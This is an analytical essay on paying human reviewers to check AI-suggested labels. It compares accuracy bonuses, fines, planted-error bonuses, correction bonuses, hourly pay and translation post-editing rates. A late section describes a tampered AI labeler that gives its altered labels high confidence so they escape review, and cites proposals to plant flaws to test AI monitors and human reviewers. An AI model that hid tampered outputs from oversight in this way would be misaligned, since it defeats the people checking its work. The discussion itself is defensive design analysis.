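Yin and colleagues also prove a result for any rule under which pay depends only on the number of correct labels and rises with it. Such rules include bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks, and payments for agreeing with other reviewers who work independently. If reviewers care only about average pay, the expected payment per item must be at least *C* log(1/*p*), with a different constant *C*. This lower bound still grows without limit as the AI improves, but far more slowly than 1/*p*. In the example, it is about 0.48 at a 5% error rate, 0.74 at 1% and 1.11 at 0.1%.

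A linear rule thus costs far more than the theorem's lower bound for any rule. A client can close much of this gap by paying for batches instead of single labels. Suppose the only pay is a bonus of 19.4 for a batch of 20 labels that are all correct. If the AI's error rate is 5%, a reviewer who approves everything unread earns the bonus 36% of the time, and one who works at effort 0.8 earns it 82% of the time. The reviewer's best choice is again an effort of 0.8, and the expected pay is about 0.79 per item, compared with 15.84 under the linear rule. At a 1% error rate, a batch of 100 and a bonus of 97.5 produce the same effort for about 0.80 per item.

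With a 0.1% error rate and a batch of 1,000, the cost is still about 0.80, which is less than the theorem's minimum of 1.11. That minimum applies when one pay rule has to work at every error rate, while this client changes the rule whenever the AI improves. A client therefore can't set a rule once and leave it in place, but the theorem doesn't show that paying for accuracy must become unaffordable for a client who can keep enlarging the batches. If the batch size is fixed, the cost rises in proportion to 1/*p*.

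Laux (2001), in *Limited-Liability and Incentive Contracting with Multiple Projects*, showed that pooling several projects under one manager makes it easier to motivate the manager when pay can't fall below zero. *Double or Nothing* (2014) proposes a similarly strict rule for crowdwork, which pays nothing if a worker gets any known-answer question wrong.

Pooling has serious drawbacks, though. The client has to know the right answer to every item in the batch, and a reviewer who works as hard as the client wants still loses the whole bonus about one time in five. Changing one correct label, or one mistake by the auditor, also costs the reviewer the whole bonus. A reviewer who realizes halfway through a batch that they have made a mistake has no reason to check the rest.

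### What fines would change

These results assume that payments can't be negative, an assumption contract theorists call limited liability. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that it reflects the unequal positions of the two sides and rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions.

Fines are one of those solutions. Suppose the client pays a flat 0.48 per item and fines the reviewer 16 for each wrong label. At a 5% AI error rate, the reviewer does best by choosing an effort of 0.8, and the fines average 0.16 per item. The reviewer keeps an average of 0.32, which exactly compensates for the effort. If the AI error rate falls to 1%, a fine of 80 produces the same effort, and the fines still average 0.16. The client's expected cost therefore no longer rises as the AI improves, which removes the paradox.

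But a fine of 80 is the pay for 167 items. If the client audits only one label in 20, the fine has to be 1,600, which is the pay for more than 3,300 items. Few people would accept those terms, and a vendor can't easily collect more than it owes the reviewer. The vendor could withhold a month's pay after a bad audit, but that is a form of pooling, with the same drawbacks. The threat of removal may be the closest real equivalent to a large fine.

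### A bonus for correcting planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose doesn't depend on the AI's own errors. The client picks a random share *ρ* of the items, shows a deliberately wrong suggestion on each, and pays a bonus *b* for every one the reviewer corrects. Reviewers know the share and the bonus, but not which items are planted. For reviewers who care only about average pay, the best effort satisfies

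*ρb* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*)

The left side is the extra bonus a reviewer can expect from slightly more effort, and the right side is the payment that would just compensate for that effort. The AI error rate doesn't appear on either side. In the simple version, *e* = *ρb*, so planting errors in 5% of items and paying a bonus of 16 for each one corrected gives an effort of 0.8, which means the reviewer corrects 80% of the planted errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.8 × 16 = 0.64 per item, whether the AI is wrong on 5% of items or 0.1%.

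Effort added the same 0.64 to the reviewer's pay when the client paid for correct labels. The planted-error bonus gives the same incentive without also paying the reviewer for the AI's accuracy.

Contract theory helps explain why this is cheaper. Dütting and colleagues note that if a worker has just two possible actions, the best contract pays only for the outcome whose probability rises by the largest factor when the worker makes an effort. At a 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors is only 1.04 times as likely to produce a correct label as one who approves everything unread, and about 2.3 times as likely to produce a perfect batch of 20. A reviewer who approves everything never corrects a planted error, so a correction is much better evidence of effort.

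In the earlier example with pay of 3 cents per item, a bonus of about $2.35 per corrected error would make checking worthwhile if errors were planted in 5% of items. If the AI's error rate fell from 5% to 1%, the bonus could fall to about $2.21, whereas the penalty needed under random audits rose from $44 to $204. The bonus is still expensive, adding 10 or 11 cents to the average cost of an item, because it has to replace what the reviewer could have earned by rushing.

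The client can plant fewer errors and pay a larger bonus for each. Planting errors in 1% of items with a bonus of 80 also gives an effort of 0.8, but the reviewer's pay then depends more on luck. Yin and colleagues calculate the best share of items to plant errors in when the client wants to estimate an average from the labels. With a base payment of 1 per item, a bonus of 16 and negligible planting costs, their formula gives about 5.9%.

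If 5% of the items are planted, the client also pays for 1,000 reviews to get 950 new labels, because it already knows the answers to the other 50. It has to find items with known answers, give them believable wrong suggestions, and restore the correct labels afterwards. If it forgot to restore them, and reviewers had missed 20% of the planted errors, the test itself would make 1% of the labels in the dataset wrong.

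The bonus also has a loophole, because the model leaves out the possibility that reviewers change correct labels. If labels are yes or no, a reviewer could reverse every suggestion without looking, correct all the planted errors and collect 0.8 per item, more than the 0.64 they would earn by checking honestly. The client would have to account for needless changes before paying the bonus. This loophole is less of a threat when there are many possible labels, because the reviewer has to find the right one to earn anything.

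### Making planted errors look natural

If reviewers could spot every planted error without any effort, they would correct those and approve everything else unread. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors hard to spot. The client can alter a suggestion, for example by moving the edge of a box, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. Or the client can reuse mistakes that the AI made and people later corrected. These look natural, but the client needs a stock of them.

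A client that reuses past mistakes can plant only errors that someone once caught. If earlier reviewers consistently missed a certain kind of error, such as one that is noticeable only to someone who knows an obscure annotation rule, the client has no examples of it to plant. The bonus would then reward reviewers for looking for the kinds of errors that people already find.

Many airports use a similar, long-established method called threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags. Security screeners see threats more often as a result, and they get feedback on their performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can return to screening.

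Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat inside a bag. These figures probably overstate how often screeners recognize a fake at work, because the participants knew that every image was fake and had just spent an hour learning about typical flaws. The difference between trays and bags suggests that a client should test its planted errors separately for each type of item.

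The bonus still increases effort when reviewers can recognize some of the planted errors, but by less. Yin and colleagues show that a reviewer's effort on an ordinary item depends on how likely they think it is to be planted. Suppose reviewers recognize 34% of planted errors at a glance. Only about 3.4% of the remaining items are planted, so a bonus of 16 produces an effort of about 0.54 instead of 0.8. The client could restore the effort by raising the bonus to about 24, but some of that money would pay reviewers for spotting obvious fakes.

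Yin and colleagues argue that planted errors that are easy to fix can still serve their purpose if finding them requires careful checking. This seems right for proofreading, where most of the work is careful reading. The argument would not apply to a planted outline that is visibly in the wrong place, because it can be spotted without careful checking.

### What reviewers know and how they respond

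The model also assumes that reviewers know the AI error rate, the share of items with planted errors and their own chance of catching an error, and then choose the level of effort that earns them the most. Real reviewers have to learn these from experience. Someone who reviews 1,000 items a day, 5% of them with planted errors, would see about 50 planted errors a day and would soon learn from regular bonus payments that checking is worth the effort. Reviewers would learn this faster if they were told immediately which items earned a bonus, but this would also help them recognize planted errors.

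Yin and colleagues tested one departure from the model by simulating reviewers who responded to the bonus only 25% to 75% as strongly as its design assumed. Effort fell in proportion, but the method still did better than the alternatives. In the simple example, a reviewer who responded half as strongly would choose an effort of 0.4.

People can also misjudge an AI in ways that money doesn't easily correct, as the overconfident answers to the film questions showed. Telling reviewers that 5% of suggestions are deliberately wrong would at least give them a concrete reason for doubt. Some professionals instead give an AI's predictions too little weight. This is partly why, in a study of hundreds of radiologists that Wharton describes, those with access to an AI did about as well as those without it. Paying such people to be more suspicious might not improve their decisions.

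Rare errors may be harder to notice even for people who are trying. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. In the model, the chance of catching an error depends only on effort. If that chance also falls as errors get rarer, paying for accuracy works even less well than the theorems imply.

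Planted errors could help even without a bonus. If an AI is wrong on 1% of items and the client plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see a wrong suggestion about 6% of the time. That is still far below the 50% in the experiments, so the benefit might be modest.

### The simulated savings

Yin and colleagues report that their method cuts the budget needed for a given level of precision by about 80% in one test and 70% in another. The first test used a Pew survey to estimate how many Americans approved of what Joe Biden and Donald Trump said after the 2020 election. The second estimated how strongly two properties of proteins are related. Payments in the comparison methods were also high enough to produce an effort of 0.8.

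The datasets are real, but the reviewers are simulated, and they put in exactly the effort the formula predicts and never change a correct label. The savings therefore follow from the model and are not evidence of how paid people behave. The savings also come from both the bonus and a method for choosing which items people review. They concern the precision of an estimate, which matters less to a client who needs every label in a training set to be right.

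The published algorithm may also understate the cost. It sets the bonus so that the expected bonus equals the base payment, but its formula for the cost per item counts only the base payment and the cost of planting errors. If the simulations used that formula and planting cost little, counting the bonus would double the cost and reduce the savings to about 60% and 40%, which would still be a large improvement.

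### An AI labeler that someone has tampered with

Paying for accuracy is probably weakest against tampering, although Yin and colleagues don't model an attacker. In the earlier example of 50 altered labels out of 100,000, if all the other labels were correct, the client would have to pay 1,600 per correct label to get an effort of 0.8. Most AI labelers also make ordinary mistakes, which give reviewers more reason to check. But an attacker could put the altered labels among items on which reviewers have learned that the AI is never wrong.

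Planted errors can keep reviewers checking those items too, as long as the client plants some among them. Two of the method's refinements could undermine this. Yin and colleagues suggest paying larger bonuses on difficult items, which the client could identify from the AI's confidence, and sending people more of the items the AI is likely to get wrong. Both save money if the AI's errors are accidental. But if a tampered AI assigns high confidence to its altered labels, few people will review them, and those who do will have little to gain by checking.

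The client also can't plant examples of an attack it doesn't know about. Reviewers who have learned to look for misplaced boxes may overlook a correctly placed box with a subtly wrong name. Planting many kinds of error would help, as long as some of them require the same kind of check that would catch the attack.

Two papers propose similar tests for people who oversee other AI systems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in the output of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to see whether users catch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety reviewers, because other AI systems do most of the monitoring. It proposes that companies measure how many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, and says no company has yet published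 a comparable test of its human reviewers.

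## Pay designs that reward catching errors

Besides paying for planted errors, clients could pay reviewers for catching the AI's own mistakes, pay extra for answers that people reach without the AI, or stop rewarding speed. A bonus for high overall accuracy is simpler, but in Jain and colleagues' study, even an extra hour's pay didn't significantly raise fact-checkers' accuracy.

### A bonus for working without the AI

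In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the item alone. A right final answer earns *γ* and a wrong one costs *β*, and solving takes effort worth *λ*. The AI is right with probability *P*_AI, and the person working alone with probability *P*_H. Accepting brings an expected *P*_AI*γ* − (1 − *P*_AI)*β*, and solving brings *P*_H*γ* − (1 − *P*_H)*β* − *λ*. A rational person therefore accepts when

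*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving is worth 1 penny. Solving is then worth the effort only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than about 17 percentage points, so someone who is right 90% of the time will accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 73% of the time. That person may already know both probabilities exactly, in which case more information about the AI wouldn't change the decision.

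The researchers propose a bonus *θ* for a right answer that the person reaches alone. The condition for accepting becomes

*P*_AI ≥ *P*_H + (*θP*_H − *λ*)/(*γ* + *β*)

A bonus of *λ*/*P*_H, or 1.1 pence in the example, makes the person accept only when the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. A larger bonus makes the person solve some items alone even when the AI is more likely to be right. If the reward and the bonus are both 3 pence, the right-hand side is about 1.47, so the person would solve the item alone even if the AI were perfect.

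To test such bonuses, the researchers gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph came with the AI's label and its confidence in that label. Participants could follow the label or classify the image themselves on a screen that didn't show it. The AI was right on about half of the images. Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes, all of which paid up to £1.80.

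| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra for a correct answer reached alone | None | 3p | 6p if the AI's confidence is below 50% |
| AI's label followed | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
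| Images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people follow the AI less. Averaged across the experiment's three types of image, people followed it about 48% of the time without a bonus, 21% with a bonus on every image and 33% with the targeted bonus. These averages exaggerate the drop somewhat, because they give extra weight to people who almost always or almost never followed the AI.

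The effect on accuracy is doubtful. The researchers report the differences as highly significant, but they are about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small for an ordinary test with 60 people per group to distinguish from chance. There is also little sign that targeting the bonus helped. People with the targeted bonus were 1.3 percentage points more accurate than people with no bonus on images that carried the bonus, and 1.0 points more accurate on the others. They also reported a higher mental load and finished fewer images, so they produced about 15.4 correct labels in five minutes, compared with 16.3 for people with no bonus and 17.0 for people with a bonus on every image.

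The bonus on every image had a loophole, since participants could choose to solve an image and then enter the AI's label. Without a bonus, someone who followed the AI on all 30 images would earn about 90 pence. The researchers halved the reward so that following every label and honestly solving every image would each earn about 45 pence, but someone who used the loophole on every image could still earn 90 pence. Some participants admitted entering the AI's label this way when they agreed with it. The 45.4% in the table also includes honest agreement, since anyone who correctly solves an image that the AI got right will give the same answer as the AI.

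Copying would be even easier in ordinary label review, where the suggestion usually stays on the screen. A targeted bonus reduces this problem because the AI's label is less likely to be right where the bonus applies. But it gives reviewers no reason to look for errors the AI made confidently.

### Paying for each confirmed correction

A client can prevent reviewers from earning a bonus by copying the AI's suggestions if it pays the bonus only when a reviewer flags a suggestion as wrong and a second person confirms the error. *Beat the Machine* describes a similar system, which asked people to find cases an AI model got wrong and paid them in proportion to the size of the error. They found more errors than standard methods did, including many more where the model was confident. However, they were free to look for difficult cases, while a reviewer has to work through assigned items whose suggested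 labels are mostly right.

Suppose the client pays a bonus *B* for flagging a true error and deducts a penalty *F* for flagging a correct label. If a suggestion has a chance *x* of being wrong, flagging it brings an expected *xB* − (1 − *x*)*F*. Flagging therefore pays when

*x* > *F*/(*B* + *F*)

With a bonus of $0.50 and a penalty of $0.05, the threshold is about 9%, so reviewers earn money on average by flagging doubtful-looking suggestions even when those suggestions are probably right. This suits a client who would rather pay for a second look than miss an error.

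An approve-all reviewer never earns the bonus. A reviewer who flags everything unread earns it on a share *p* of the items and pays the penalty on the rest, so the AI error rate has to be below 9% too. The next table shows what that reviewer would gain or lose. It also shows how large a bonus would make checking worthwhile in the earlier review example, first for a reviewer on hourly pay who wants 1 cent per item for the effort, and then for one who earns 3 cents per item. (These bonuses assume no false alarms.)

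| AI error rate | Flagging everything, per item | Bonus needed with hourly pay | Bonus needed with per-item pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +17 cents | $0.03 | $0.43 |
| 10% | +0.5 cents | $0.11 | $1.18 |
| 5% | −2.3 cents | $0.22 | $2.18 |
| 1% | −4.5 cents | $1.11 | $10.18 |

For a reviewer on hourly pay, a 50-cent bonus for each error caught and a 5-cent penalty for each correct label flagged would work if 5% of the AI's labels are wrong. If only 1% are wrong, the bonus is too small. In a queue of the AI's least confident labels, where 40% may be wrong, the same terms would reward reviewers for flagging everything. The client therefore has to set the bonus and penalty separately for each queue.

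A better AI needn't make this design more expensive, because the client pays the larger bonus less often. With hourly pay, the bonuses in the table cost about $10 per 1,000 items whether the AI's error rate is 5% or 1%. But the reviewer's income depends more on luck when errors are rarer. At a 1% error rate, a careful reviewer on per-item pay would find about six errors in an eight-hour day and earn about $86. On roughly one day in eight, the same reviewer would find three or fewer and earn $52 or less.

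The second person only has to check the labels that the reviewer flags. If 5% of labels are wrong, and the reviewer catches 90% of those errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct labels, the reviewer will flag about 55 of every 1,000 items. At 40 seconds each and $15 an hour, checking them costs about $9. But checking only flagged labels doesn't reveal the errors the reviewer approved, so the client still needs audits or planted errors to measure the catch rate.

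A confirmer who tends to side with the AI can weaken the bonus's incentive. If the confirmer wrongly rejects 40% of true catches, the expected reward for flagging a real error falls from 50 cents to 28, and the chance of an error at which flagging becomes worthwhile rises from 9% to about 15%. To reduce this bias, the client could show the confirmer both labels in random order without identifying the AI's. The confirmer also shouldn't work for whoever saves money when a flag is rejected.

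Confirming that a reviewer caught a real error delays payment. *In search of a fair MTPE pricing model* (Sakamoto and Bawa Mason, 2024) describes a translation company that paid freelancers according to how much they edited but didn't own the software to measure this. The freelancers had to wait for the client to calculate the amount. A reviewer who waits weeks for a verdict also loses the immediate feedback that may have helped the puzzle-solvers reject wrong advice.

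Disputes could easily cost more than the 50-cent bonus. Ten minutes of an adjudicator's time at $15 an hour costs $2.50, five times as much. Rather than refuse appeals, a vendor would often spend less by paying the bonus when the evidence is unclear and investigating only reviewers with many doubtful flags.

### What translators' pay shows

Translation companies have long paid people to correct machine translations, a job called machine translation post-editing. They pay by the word, by the hour, or by how much of the machine's text the translator changes. Paying by the amount changed resembles a bonus for corrections, except that nobody has to confirm that the machine was wrong.

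Girletti and Lefer (2024), in *Introducing MTPE Pricing in Translator Training*, had 20 students correct a machine translation of a 196-word product description and then calculated their pay under each method. (Nobody actually paid them.)

| Pay rule | Average | Range | If the student changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents per word | €15.68 | Same for everyone | €15.68 |
| 50 cents per minute | €8.63 | €2 to €32.50 | €0 by the software's clock |
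| 1 to 10 cents per word, depending on the share edited | €8.62 | €7.84 to €15.68 | €1.96 |

Pay by the word strongly favors haste. The fastest student, who took about 4 minutes, would have earned roughly €235 an hour, and the slowest, who took about 65 minutes, would have earned €14.50. Pay by the minute removes that advantage, but the software didn't record time spent reading a sentence that the student left unchanged. A vendor using such a log would pay nothing for carefully checking a suggestion and finding it correct, which is the most common result of a careful check.

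Pay by the amount edited also undervalues careful reading and rewards needless changes, sometimes heavily. In the students' price list, the rate doubled from 4 to 8 cents per word once they had changed more than a quarter of the text. Nobody changed more than 28%, so the two students who earned €15.68 got twice as much as the others for a few extra edits at most. Smaller rate increases would make needless edits less tempting. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of gender bias in machine translation, uses an existing price list that pays 35% of the full word rate when the translator edits less than 10% of the text and 40% for 10% to 20%. On a 1,000-word text at 9 cents a word, reaching the 10% threshold adds €4.50.

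A flat per-word rate carries the opposite risk, according to the same study. Translations referring to women needed more correction, and translators who aren't paid for the extra work might make fewer edits than necessary.

Sakamoto and Bawa Mason held a focus group with representatives of eight translation companies. One participant warned that dishonest translators might over-edit to raise their pay, and said that people who are paid for speed stop researching unfamiliar terms. But the group considered hourly pay the least useful payment method, because clients want to know the price before they order.

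Translators mostly prefer hourly pay for this work. In *Lost in compensation*, Girletti and Lefer (2025) found that 59 of 81 freelancers in Belgium and 76 of 94 in Switzerland considered it the most suitable method. But agencies that hired the Belgian freelancers paid by the word in 63 of 79 cases.

The survey also compares pay with and without a machine's first draft, a rare public comparison that is missing for data labels. The Belgian freelancers' average agency rate was about 40% lower per word for post-editing than for translation. *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* (Terribile, 2023) found that post-editing was 66% faster on average in a translation company's records of 90 million words. At that speed, the discount would leave hourly earnings about the same. But the difference ranged from 130% faster to 7% slower, depending on the languages, so a single discount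 based on the average would pay some translators less per hour for post-editing than for translation.

Terribile also tested whether the amount edited indicates how long the work takes. Speed had a moderate correlation with edits to the machine's text (−0.37, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and a weak one (−0.19) when the count included edits to text reused from earlier translations. Someone may spend ten minutes checking a term that turns out to be right, or two seconds deleting a paragraph. Terribile concludes that the results don't support paying by the amount edited.

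None of these studies measured how many errors translators missed under each method, so they can't show which method produces the best checking. They only show how the methods distribute pay and what people in the industry worry about.

### Removing the reward for haste

A client can also encourage checking by making it less profitable to approve labels without reading them. The most direct way is to pay by the hour with no item quota. At a 5% error rate, the correction bonus can then be 22 cents instead of $2.18, because it no longer has to make up for the pay a reviewer would lose by slowing down.

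This makes the reviewer's income depend much less on confirmed catches. With per-item pay and a $2.18 bonus, those catches supply about 77% of a careful reviewer's earnings. With $15 an hour and a 22-cent bonus, they supply about 5%, so a mistaken confirmer or a batch with few errors reduces the reviewer's income only slightly. It doesn't make careful review much cheaper, because the client pays for the same hours either way.

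If the vendor keeps per-item pay or a quota, it can at least give extra credit for corrections. In the earlier example, a credit of 18 cents would cover the pay a reviewer loses in the 60 seconds it takes to fix an error. Under a quota of 120 items an hour, a correction could count as two extra items. Where each item has a countdown, the clock could stop when the reviewer flags an error. These measures remove the penalty for fixing an error the reviewer has already noticed, but they don't compensate for the time spent looking for errors.

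A credit is also easy to exploit if nobody confirms the corrections. A reviewer who carelessly changed every label, spending 20 seconds on each, would earn 21 cents per item, or $37.80 an hour. The vendor could reduce this risk by paying for the time spent on a correction, up to a limit, and auditing some of the changes. Paying more for difficult items raises similar problems, since somebody has to decide which ones are difficult. Mercor warns that rates adjusted for complexity are less transparent to annotators and lead to disputes.

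Under its *fair rate policy*, the translation company Translated bases its rates on "time to edit", the measured time professionals need to check and correct machine suggestions. In its example, a translator who handles 600 words an hour earns €24. If better suggestions let her handle 900, she earns €30, so her hourly pay rises by 25% while the rate per word falls from 4 cents to about 3.3. The translator and the company thus share the savings. But because the rate per word is based on typical checking time, a translator who doesn't check still earns the most per hour.

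The client could also hide the suggestion on a random 10% of items until the reviewer has entered a label, so the reviewer can't simply approve it. In the *MRMR* project, labeling took 10 minutes per question and validating took 4. At those speeds, handling a tenth of the items this way would add about 15% to the total time.

Reviewers would know which items they had to label before seeing a suggestion, so they could work carefully on those and approve the rest unread. The client can detect this by comparing how often a reviewer disagrees with the AI on the two kinds of item. If a reviewer's labels differ from the AI's on 9 of 100 items labeled first, but on none of 900 items with a visible suggestion, the reviewer is probably not checking the suggestions. A smaller gap would be harder to interpret, because a good suggestion can legitimately change someone's mind. A reviewer could also hide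 the gap by secretly consulting another AI.

The evidence for this method is indirect. Jain and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely less on an AI after committing to their own answer, but this doesn't show that labeling some items first makes people more careful on the others. The image experiment didn't test this either, since every participant saw the AI's label before deciding whether to solve the image.

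### Whether payments crowd out care

Paying reviewers for each error they catch might weaken the conscientiousness that makes some of them check without a reward. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue that relying only on financial rewards can lower data quality. They cite a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Children promised a reward later spent less of their free time drawing than those who got an unexpected reward or none. Their pictures were also slightly worse.

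A reward may make people care less about an activity because they start to see the reward as their reason for doing it, or because the activity feels less like a free choice. The researchers expect a vicious circle on data platforms, in which contributors care less about the work, clients add incentives and controls, and contributors then look for faster ways to collect the money. They contrast this with Wikipedia, where unpaid volunteers produce good work.

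The drawing experiment is weak evidence about label review because its main result concerns what children did for fun after the rewards had stopped, and few people would review labels for fun. Most reviewers also already have a strong incentive to finish quickly. Replacing per-item pay with hourly pay would weaken that incentive without adding another.

The objection has more force against large bonuses and fines. Unpaid volunteers found slightly more dips in the planet-search data than any paid group, and some participants in the emissions experiment said the work itself motivated them. If a project pays separately for catching errors, such people may start to ask whether each check is worth the money. Some participants in the image experiment began choosing whatever earned the bonus. Santy and colleagues accept small incentives that draw attention to useful behavior. A 22-cent bonus on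 top of hourly pay fits that advice much better than a $10 bonus that makes up most of someone's income.

### Fines on ambiguous items

Penalties for false alarms are riskier still, because some labels have no clear right answer. If two experts would disagree about an item, whether a reviewer is fined for flagging it depends on which expert checks the flag. Reviewers would soon learn to approve such items, and the client would lose its best warning that the instructions are unclear.

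Small fines can also matter to people on low pay. A reviewer who checks 84 items an hour and wrongly flags 5% of the correct labels makes about four false alarms an hour. A fine of 5 cents for each would cost them about 20 cents an hour. That is little to someone earning $15 an hour, but it is about a sixth of the $1.22 an hour that microtask workers in Egypt reported on average. Bonuses for real catches would usually more than cover the loss, but not if the batch has few errors or the confirmer favors the AI.

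The client could instead deduct money for false alarms from bonuses but not from base pay, and settle each reviewer's account once a month. At a 5% error rate, someone who flagged 1,000 items without reading them would end up about $22.50 below zero and get no bonus. The long period matters because the same person would sometimes earn a bonus by chance if accounts were settled every 20 items. Reviewers should also be able to mark an item as unclear without gaining or losing money, and a deduction should require two confirmers to agree independently that the AI was right.

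### The designs compared

The table takes its figures for label review from the earlier example. "Changing everything" means flagging or altering every suggestion unread.

| Design | Approving everything earns | Changing everything earns | Cost to the client | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for high overall accuracy | The full bonus if the AI alone is accurate enough | Nothing | Mostly pays for the AI's own accuracy | Little or no effect in two experiments |
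| Bonus for all independent answers | No bonus, unless the person re-enters the AI's labels | The bonus when a guess is right | Pays for many answers that match the AI's | Less reliance, more copying and no clear change in accuracy in *When Thinking Pays Off* |
| Bonus where the AI is unsure | As above, but copying pays less | As above, on fewer items | Slower work, and needs reliable confidence scores | Less reliance and a small, uncertain gain in accuracy in the same experiment |
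| Bonus per confirmed correction | No bonus | A loss if the AI error rate is below *F*/(*B* + *F*), a gain if it is above | About $10 in bonuses and $9 for confirmation per 1,000 items, plus hourly pay | People found more errors in *Beat the Machine*, but not while reviewing assigned labels |
| Bonus for planted errors | No bonus | Every bonus on yes-or-no labels, unless needless changes count against it | Bonuses, and reviews of items with known answers | Simulated reviewers only |
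| Pay by amount edited | Very little | The most | Low when the AI is good, but careful reading goes unpaid | One company representative warned of over-editing, and Terribile found that edits predict time poorly |
| Hourly pay without a quota | The full wage | The full wage | About 18 cents per label at $15 an hour | Planet-searchers paid by the minute were slower and somewhat more accurate |
| Time credit for corrections | Normal pay but no credit | A credit for every item, unless someone confirms the changes | 18 cents per correction | Indirect: people rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type a correction |
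| Labeling 10% of items first | Normal pay on the other 90% | Normal pay on the other 90% | About 15% more time at *MRMR*'s speeds | Indirect: people rely less on AI after committing to an answer |
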